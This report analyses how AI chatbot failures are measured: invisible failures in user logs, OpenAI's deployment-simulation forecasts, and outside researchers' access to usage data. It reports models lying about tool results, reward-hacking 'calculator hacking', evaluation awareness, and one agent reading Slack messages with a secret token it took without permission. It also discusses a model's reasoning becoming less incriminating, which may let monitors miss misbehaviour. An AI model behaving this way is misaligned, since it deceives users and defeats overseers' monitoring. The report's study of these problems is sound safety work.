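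| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without saying so |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot is wrong but sounds certain, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's original goal |
| Death spiral | The chatbot keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections |
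| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot contradicts itself without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | Someone notices the problem, but the solution is incomplete |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal is not met, and no other type explains why |

Walkaways were the most common type, and silent mismatches and confidence traps were also frequent. A walkaway is especially hard to identify because a user who gave up leaves just as one who got enough from an imperfect answer does.

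The 79% probably overstates how often people keep quiet about a mistake, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react in the text. In conversations where the user sent several messages, 50% of the failures were invisible. That figure is more useful, and it still means that half of the failed conversations drew no complaint.

The overall failure rate is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels for whether and how a conversation failed, but both worked from the same summary of signals. When they read the conversations instead, agreement fell to 86%. The researchers did not measure accuracy against human labels.

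WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and couldn't object to them. One of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the answers, including its own.

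Failures were most likely to be visible in software development, where a user can run the code and see it crash. In creative writing, the typical failure was a response that didn't match the request but drew no complaint from the user. A provider that prioritized fixes by the number of complaints would therefore tend to fix coding problems first, even if its answers were worse on subjects where mistakes are harder to notice.

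### Political answers that people rarely check

Politics is one of those subjects. Rutgers University studied ChatGPT conversations shared by its panel of volunteers and found that users reacted to an answer in only 19% of political conversations. They asked for evidence in 0.22% and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. In 80% of disputes, they asserted a view they already held. Complaints and silence are therefore both weak evidence of whether a political answer was right.

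People may check more than these figures suggest, because the conversations don't show whether someone opened a newspaper's website afterwards. Many of the questions are also practical ones whose answers the user will eventually learn. More than half of the panel's conversations about politics, government or law concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and a tax office will usually object to an incorrect form.

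Experiments offer some reassurance about the typical answer. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found in randomised trials in the United Kingdom that people learned as much about politics from conversational AI as from searching the internet themselves. In the accompanying survey, 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them more accurate than inaccurate. The trials are better evidence than the survey because they tested what people knew and didn't rely on users to spot mistakes. But they can't rule out errors on subjects they didn't cover or in later models. If a new model began to give the wrong deadline for voter registration, users would ask for evidence in only about 22 in 10,000 political conversations, at the rate Rutgers found.

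## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

Before releasing a model, a provider can test it on requests that real people have already made, to look for mistakes that users would seldom report. OpenAI calls its version "deployment simulation". Its staff take conversations with the current model, remove the last reply, have the unreleased model write a new one, and count how many of the new replies show unwanted behaviour.

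### One forecast in five steps

Williams and colleagues used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "lying about tools", their term for misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, for example by citing a web search that the model never ran.

The researchers drew user messages at random from conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. They kept each conversation through that message, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and deleted the rest. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply, using software meant to imitate ChatGPT's. Finally, an automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet.

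Fourth, the researchers fixed the list of categories and the instructions for a grader, a model that decides whether a reply belongs in a category. The grader flagged 198.2 of every 100,000 replies for lying about tools, and they used that rate as the forecast. Fifth, they ran the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations, where it flagged 206.8 per 100,000, so the forecast was 4% too low. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 65.0 would have been less than a third of the real rate.

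The same grader produced both rates, so their agreement doesn't show that the grader was right. If it wrongly flagged 50 honest replies in every 100,000 both times, the two rates would still match, but both would be too high.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues used 1.3 million conversations, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories they tracked cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment and help with violence. The other nine mostly cover deceptive behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

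The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so the rates couldn't influence these forecasts.

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers could compare the two methods in nine categories of forbidden content across three new models, which gave 27 chances to predict whether a category's rate would rise or fall.

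| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The headline result, 92% for the simulation against 54% for the difficult prompts, rests on 13 cases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so their results gave no basis for predicting the direction of change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

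When the researchers included the deceptive behaviours, the simulation got the direction of larger changes right 84% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure without mentioning that it covers only forbidden content.

Tests with difficult prompts can also show a decline in safety that doesn't appear in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies in a self-harm test fell from 96.7% to 90.1% with an August update, while an experiment with real users showed no increase in bad replies. Both results can be right because the test used simulated users designed to provoke bad replies over a long conversation, and few real users behave like that.

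The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts are, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

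The main test compared the simulation with exactly that assumption, that every rate stays the same. It scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, then

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

and a lower score is better. The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the simulation's score minus the score for no change, multiplied by 10,000, so a negative number favours the simulation.

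| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −9.7 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +0.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +5.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +10.0 |
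| All 20 categories, added up | | | | +6.5 |

Overall, the simulation did slightly worse than assuming no change, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66 in a test of whether the simulation was better). Its worse predictions for fabricated facts cancelled out its better predictions for lying about tools. Rare behaviours hardly affected the result. Both methods greatly underestimated extremism, but that counts for little in the score.

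The inaccurate prediction for fabricated facts may partly be a measurement problem. A reply counts as fabricated if the model presents something as true when its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in this category. The researchers had also copied GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better, but they corrected the number and published the less favourable result.

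The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases in which the assumption was badly wrong. Before a release, a provider doesn't know which rates will change that much, only which ones the simulation predicts will.

For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those cases. The simulation predicted that rates of harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall, but all three rose. A safety team that relied on these forecasts would have worried less about three problems that were becoming more common.

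In six of nine categories, the simulation's estimates were closer to the real rates than estimates from the difficult prompts were. This advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat it as confirmed because they had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates. With the forecasts they registered before the release, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

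### Calculator hacking

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. Even if the answer is correct, the user may believe it came from an outside source. OpenAI first saw this in GPT-5.1 and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

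The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases at the predicted rate and about 70 at the real one.

Such an error can arise because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation's software differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations.

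| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own openings, and real GPT-5.4 traffic | The software environment |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's openings, and on its own | The conversations |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's openings, and real GPT-5.4 traffic | Both, which gives the full error of the forecast |

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Because the two errors multiply, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, that is good news, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

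Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find new problems. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release. This was a fairly easy test, because calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1 and OpenAI already knew about it.

For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new type of misbehaviour in 700,000 real conversations. The researchers conclude from this that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 20 cases in a sample of that size. This assumes that the audit never misses a type with at least ten cases in the sample, which one successful detection only weakly supports.

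OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship model. The company had improved its software by then, and when it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, the earlier simulation had also found almost no calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, so only real traffic could show whether the behaviour had stopped.

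OpenAI never completed the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much to compare its published forecasts fairly with the real rates. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts are improving.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both equally would cancel out. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the rise too small to change the model's overall risk. Its statistical test was lenient and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change could appear to have changed.

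### Whether the model notices the test

A forecast is of little use if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They also study metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it.

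Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, simulated traffic and traditional tests, all with GPT-5.2. For the first measure in the table, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two measures, a monitor read the model's written reasoning.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
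| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model's reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.84% to 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 recognised traditional tests mostly by their form, such as exam questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

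This is the most convincing result in the study. The differences are very large and appear in both chat and coding tests, public or not. But the figures come from one model, GPT-5.2, and a later model may detect differences that it did not.

### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are harder to simulate because one reply can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the unreleased model used real tools, it could delete real files during the test. The files may also have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model write what each tool would have returned.

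This second model could see the original session and run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services. The researchers tested the approach on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex.

A judge model tested the realism by comparing a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and trying to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the second model had no such help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had repeatedly adjusted both models' instructions, so a different judge might do better. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, which is when a forecast would be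 most useful.

OpenAI later used the method to estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The simulation showed more of these actions than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of the staff's real use showed an increase of similar size. The match is encouraging, but the estimate wasn't a pure forecast, because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol that staff were already using.

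In September 2026 OpenAI applied the method to its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 34 seriously objectionable replies from Astra and 73 from Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without the user's explicit permission.

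Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra may have noticed the simulation more often. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that the original traffic came from several models. It considers the judge test more informative. In that test, the judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time.

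OpenAI also left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its awareness. According to the same system card, Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor relies on that reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so part of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that it now misses.

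METR (2026) had raised this concern in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to the company's internal systems. A simulation alone can't do so, because a model that hides misbehaviour from the grader would get a low forecast and then a matching low measured rate.

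### Starting from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Across three GPT-5 models, predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

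Old requests can still reveal faults that first appear in a later model. When Sheahan and Carroll ran GPT-5.1 on WildChat requests, which people had typed more than a year before the model existed, they found calculator hacking at a rate similar to the rate in real use. But the prediction errors for the six categories most closely connected with agents were about 37 times as large as for the others.

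Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be chance. The effect varied between models, and Sheahan and Carroll found that predictions became much worse for those that hide their uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with published results from both methods, the ranking closely matched (rank correlation 0.97) that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Or it may only mean that both methods mainly measure common faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse.

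An OpenAI model judged all the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured those from other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### New uses and longer conversations

Old conversations can't contain requests that people will make only because a new model can handle them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its existing uses, and its successor can manage a household's bills for the first time. If this soon makes up 10% of messages and goes wrong in 1% of them, the overall rate will be

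0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

A forecast of 0.1% could be exactly right for every old use and still miss almost half of the misbehaviour.

The researchers' best answer is their comparison of conversation openings from GPT-5.2 with openings from GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 openings came from one to three weeks after its release, when people had had some time to try new things. Switching between the two sets changed each category's rate by a factor of at most about 2.5. But Williams and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how well the method would work if a new model could suddenly do something very different.

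The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, so they can't attribute all of this variation to users.

Another weakness is that the simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user responds. If a new model flatters people slightly more, some may confide in it more, and its tenth reply may be much worse than its first. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. That may hold for most of the 20 categories, since failures such as inventing a search result can appear in the first reply.

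It is less reassuring for harm that builds up slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as the simulation had predicted. Some of that gap must come from the software, because changing the openings never altered a rate by that much, but some may come from how people's conversations with the new model developed. GPT-5.4's own openings capture such changes only for the first three weeks. A provider would have to follow the same users for several months to find out whether a model gradually makes them dependent.

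## Who can check the companies' figures

OpenAI compared its forecasts with its own traffic, and nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison. Most figures on AI use have the same weakness. *AI-Wrapped* (2026), a small project that analyses chat histories exported by volunteers, points out that many of the largest studies rely on company logs that outsiders can't inspect.

### The choice of what to publish

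Critics mainly complain that the companies choose which questions to ask and which answers to release. In the MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that AI researchers think companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford.

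Publishing only some figures can mislead readers even if each one is correct. Suppose a company tracks 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and each rate rises or falls by chance between two models. About ten will fall. If the company publishes only those ten, readers will see improvement where there is none. A company may also not measure a problem at all. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so there was no figure to publish.

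Companies publish some unflattering results. OpenAI corrected an error that had made its simulation look better than it was, and Anthropic reported that Claude had confirmed some users' delusions. But readers can't tell how many other unflattering results the companies leave unpublished.

Inviting outsiders in doesn't fully solve this, because the company can set conditions. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared for their trade secrets. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move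 faster.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. The assessment was about Anthropic's research, not its customers, but the same right would be useful in studies of customer use because readers would at least know where the gaps were.

### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, Reuel, Shayne Longpre and researchers from several institutions launched the AI Observatory, a public platform meant as an independent source. They combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. According to Guo, the collection contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, dated 2023 to 2025.

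The Observatory found that Anthropic's filter for work-related conversations would remove about 48% of the collection, or nearly 12,000 conversations. This strongly affects every share calculated afterwards. If programming makes up 40% of the conversations that remain, for example, it makes up only about 21% of all conversations. The filter would also tend to remove conversations about relationships and personal health, where Anthropic found some of the highest rates of potential harm to users' judgement.

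Anthropic had a good reason to filter, because it built its Economic Index to study work, and a poem for a friend's birthday is little help in understanding how jobs are changing. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) described the Index at its launch as an effort to track the effects of AI adoption. In the Index's March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed the share of non-work use, classifying 42% of conversations on Claude.ai as personal and 12% as coursework, which leaves at most 46% for work.

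The two sources therefore give roughly similar estimates of how much use is unrelated to work, although their definitions differ. The filter is a problem mainly when people cite the Index as a description of everything Claude's users do.

The Observatory's sample has its own biases, because its users agreed to share their conversations and many of its models are old. The sample averages only about five conversations per user and 470 per model, so a use that makes up 1% of conversations would appear fewer than five times for a typical model. The 48% figure depends on how many conversations came from each of the seven datasets, and a different mix could change it considerably. The platform is therefore better suited to checking whether a company has overlooked a type of use than to correcting the company's percentages.

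### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford's SALT Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR study its usage data through Anthropic Insights, a system that summarises and groups conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. OpenAI and MIT had already combined ChatGPT conversations with survey answers in a joint study, so the claim depends on not counting joint studies as independent.

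Each team chose its own research questions. At Stanford, for example, Shao and colleagues began with themes each member had proposed independently and ended with 17 facets. Anthropic's staff helped the teams phrase their questions so the system could answer them, and its lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed the final versions. Anthropic says it did not steer the studies toward findings favorable to the company.

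The contracts let the teams publish whatever they found, subject to Anthropic's review on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. After about 60 days of analysis, the teams showed Anthropic their drafts, and it asked for some corrections to the descriptions of its method. Accuracy is the broadest ground, since a company could use it to dispute an unwelcome interpretation, but Anthropic says the conclusions remained the researchers' own.

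Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before giving the researchers any results. They shared most of those that revealed misuse, but redacted or removed the ones that explained how users had got around the company's safeguards, telling the researchers why each time. The table shows how much material this affected.

| Team | Source of about 250,000 conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
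|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out the only question for which Anthropic withheld all results, which it did because of the question's wording. Losing 4% of conversations hardly matters for a study of how people work with Claude, but it could be crucial for a study of misuse, because misuse rates are often far below 1% and the missing clusters are the ones about defeating safeguards. The percentages don't show how often users defeated safeguards, since a cluster's description may not fit every conversation in it.

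The faulty question also shows how hard it is to study conversations without reading them. Anthropic's own staff can keep rewording their questions, but the outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They rehearsed on WildChat but missed some problems because its conversations differ from Claude's traffic. Conversations donated by Claude users would probably work better for rehearsals.

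Anthropic chose the three partners, partly because it already knew and trusted them, and paid for the runs. It drew the samples, excluded business and API customers, ran the model that read the samples, and had the final say on which results to share. The researchers never saw any conversations, so they could not check whether the samples were random or the labels correct.

Anthropic has published the exact results that the teams received, so anyone can test the teams' conclusions against them. For example, a reader can work out that the SALT Lab's consequential tasks make up about 37% of all conversations rather than over half. An outside privacy audit of the same data found no way to identify a user.

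Oxford's early results call for such caution. Its researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused. Claude judged both its own behaviour and the users' feelings, and Anthropic has not validated the system for either kind of judgement. Even if the labels are right, cheerful users may prompt warm replies just as easily as warm replies make users cheerful.

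### METR's early results on time saved

METR used the pilot to study how much time Claude Code saves. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared the estimate with the actual time. The sample covered periods before and after the release of a new Claude model. Early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time than older ones, but Anthropic's account gives no figures.

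METR had already found that the effect of AI tools on developers' speed is hard to measure by experiment. METR (2026) describes an earlier study, using data from February to June 2025, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. A new experiment began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. Usage data avoid this problem because nobody has to give up the tool, but someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

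METR compared Claude's guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. But guesses can be correlated with the true times and still be consistently too high. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but the apparent speedup would double. Claude would estimate four hours for a two-hour task, so a developer who finished it with Claude in one hour would appear to have worked four times as fast instead of twice as fast.

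A constant error of this kind wouldn't spoil the comparison between models, because it would double both results. The comparison would fail if Claude overestimated some kinds of work more than others and people gave the new model more of that work. The first people to switch to a new model may also be unusually skilled. METR's sample came only from consumer accounts whose owners let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so it may not represent professional teams.

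The time spent is also uncertain. METR (2026) tried a similar method on the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its own technical staff. It estimated their working time from the messages they typed, but an agent that starts another agent can produce messages that look as if a person typed them. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, but METR could also ask its staff what they had been doing, which it can't do with Anthropic's customers.

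### OpenAI's research exchange

In June 2026, OpenAI began offering selected researchers access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement, along with a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant (OpenAI, 2026). It promises not to share conversation data "under any circumstances". The researchers do the analysis themselves, a more direct role than the teams in Anthropic's pilot had.

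OpenAI's written terms give it more influence over publication. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI. This coordination is meant to ensure, among other things, accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context", and the last could cover almost any disagreement about what a result means. How OpenAI uses that provision will matter more than its wording, but the programme is too new to judge.

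The exchange also does little for research on risk. All ten of its suggested questions concern economic effects, such as hiring, education and market structure, and OpenAI gives priority to proposals that fit its economists' interests. A study of how often ChatGPT encourages delusions would not fit these criteria well. OpenAI lists 14 researchers or teams in the first group, from universities including Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley.

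### Routes that do not need the company's permission

Outsiders can also get conversations from users, or from public pages. The table compares these routes with the data that companies release for download.

| Route | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Donated histories | How a chatbot treated the same person over months | How donors differ from other users, and what they deleted first |
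| Shared links | What several companies' products actually answered | How common an answer is in private use |
| Public datasets such as WildChat | Every label, by reading the text | Use by people who avoid being observed, and newer products |
| Downloadable totals | Arithmetic, trends and the company's interpretation | The sampling and the labels |

Donated chat histories offer the most detail about each person. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 paid participants in the United States. They contributed more than 1.1 million prompts, about 420 each, between July and October 2025. The Rutgers panel is much larger but covers only ChatGPT. Researchers can use such data to check claims about long-term behaviour, such as whether a model becomes more flattering over time. But a few thousand participants are too few to measure something that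 affects one user in 10,000.

Some people deliberately publish their chatbot conversations through shared links. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for these links and collected 142,808 conversations from five companies' chatbots. They argue that this avoids a weakness of WildChat, whose users knew that researchers would see what they typed. That is true of people who decided to share only after the conversation, but shared links introduce a different bias, because people share conversations that are funny, impressive or alarming, and few would publish one about their debts.

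The collection method affects the data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. ShareChat's sample is also very uneven, since 72% of its conversations are with ChatGPT and only 946 are with Claude. A fault that occurs in 0.05% of conversations would appear about 51 times in the ChatGPT conversations and probably not at all in the Claude ones.

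Public chat records can also lack things that the user saw. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's reply, drawn from ShareChat and WildChat. Among answers with a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% used language that suggested outside evidence, such as a mention of research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. However, ShareChat kept source citations only for Perplexity and Grok, so some ChatGPT answers may have shown links that are missing from the saved copy.

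Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 30.3% of such exchanges in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. An outsider with only one of these datasets could mistake its rate for a general fact about chatbot users. Another AI model assigned the labels, but the text is public, so a sceptic can reread the exchanges and dispute the labels. Outsiders can't do this with Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures.

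The data that companies offer for download have broad coverage but no message text. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides totals that anyone may reuse and adapt if they credit the source. Anthropic also releases figures with its Economic Index, including breakdowns by country and region. A journalist can use these files to find a trend that the company didn't emphasise, but can't tell from them whether a classifier mislabelled 5% of the messages, because the error is already in the totals.

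Surveys provide a separate check, but disagreement between a survey and a log is hard to interpret. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes a working paper by Bick and colleagues that compared workers' survey answers with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. Some correlations were as low as 0.10, so the logs were almost no help in predicting which tasks people had reported. The logs recorded 0.0% of use in "direct organisational operations", a category covering 43% of workers.

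The article's headline equates the survey answers with the tasks people actually did, but people may forget or misdescribe how they use AI. The survey and the classifier may also label the same task differently. A manager who asks a chatbot to draft a message about next week's shifts may report managing staff, while the classifier records writing. Even so, the result is a reason not to use either source alone to decide which jobs depend on AI.

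### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require reports on serious failures, but not access to ordinary usage data. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 72 imposes a broader duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. These providers are often customers of the company that made the model.

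California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's definition includes deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, for example, but would normally exclude a gradual rise in bad medical advice. Neither law requires developers to study a sample of ordinary conversations, so a company that doesn't look for such a rise may have nothing to report.

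None of these three laws gives researchers a right to usage data. In California, even the incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it covers an AI company's service only if the Commission has designated it as one.

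Users have stronger rights to their data than researchers do. In Europe they can demand a copy from the company, as the donors to the study by Karnam and colleagues did. Researchers can therefore collect usage histories without asking the company, if enough users are willing to share theirs.

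## Why a record without serious harm does not show safety

Even if outsiders could check every figure a company publishes, they would learn little about the most serious harms, because a sample may contain no cases of them. If a provider reviews 250,000 conversations and finds none in which the model helped someone build a weapon, it can conclude that such help is probably rare, but not that it never happens.

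### The rule of three

Suppose a harmful event occurs in a share p of conversations, and one event makes another neither more nor less likely. A single conversation is free of the event with probability 1 − p, and n conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

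p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a sample of 250,000 conversations contains no serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3/250,000, or 0.0012%. The sample is therefore compatible with up to 12,000 events in a billion conversations. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of events rises to about 18,400.

When a medical trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions matter when a review of customers' conversations with AI models finds no serious harm.

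### Linked conversations and missed cases

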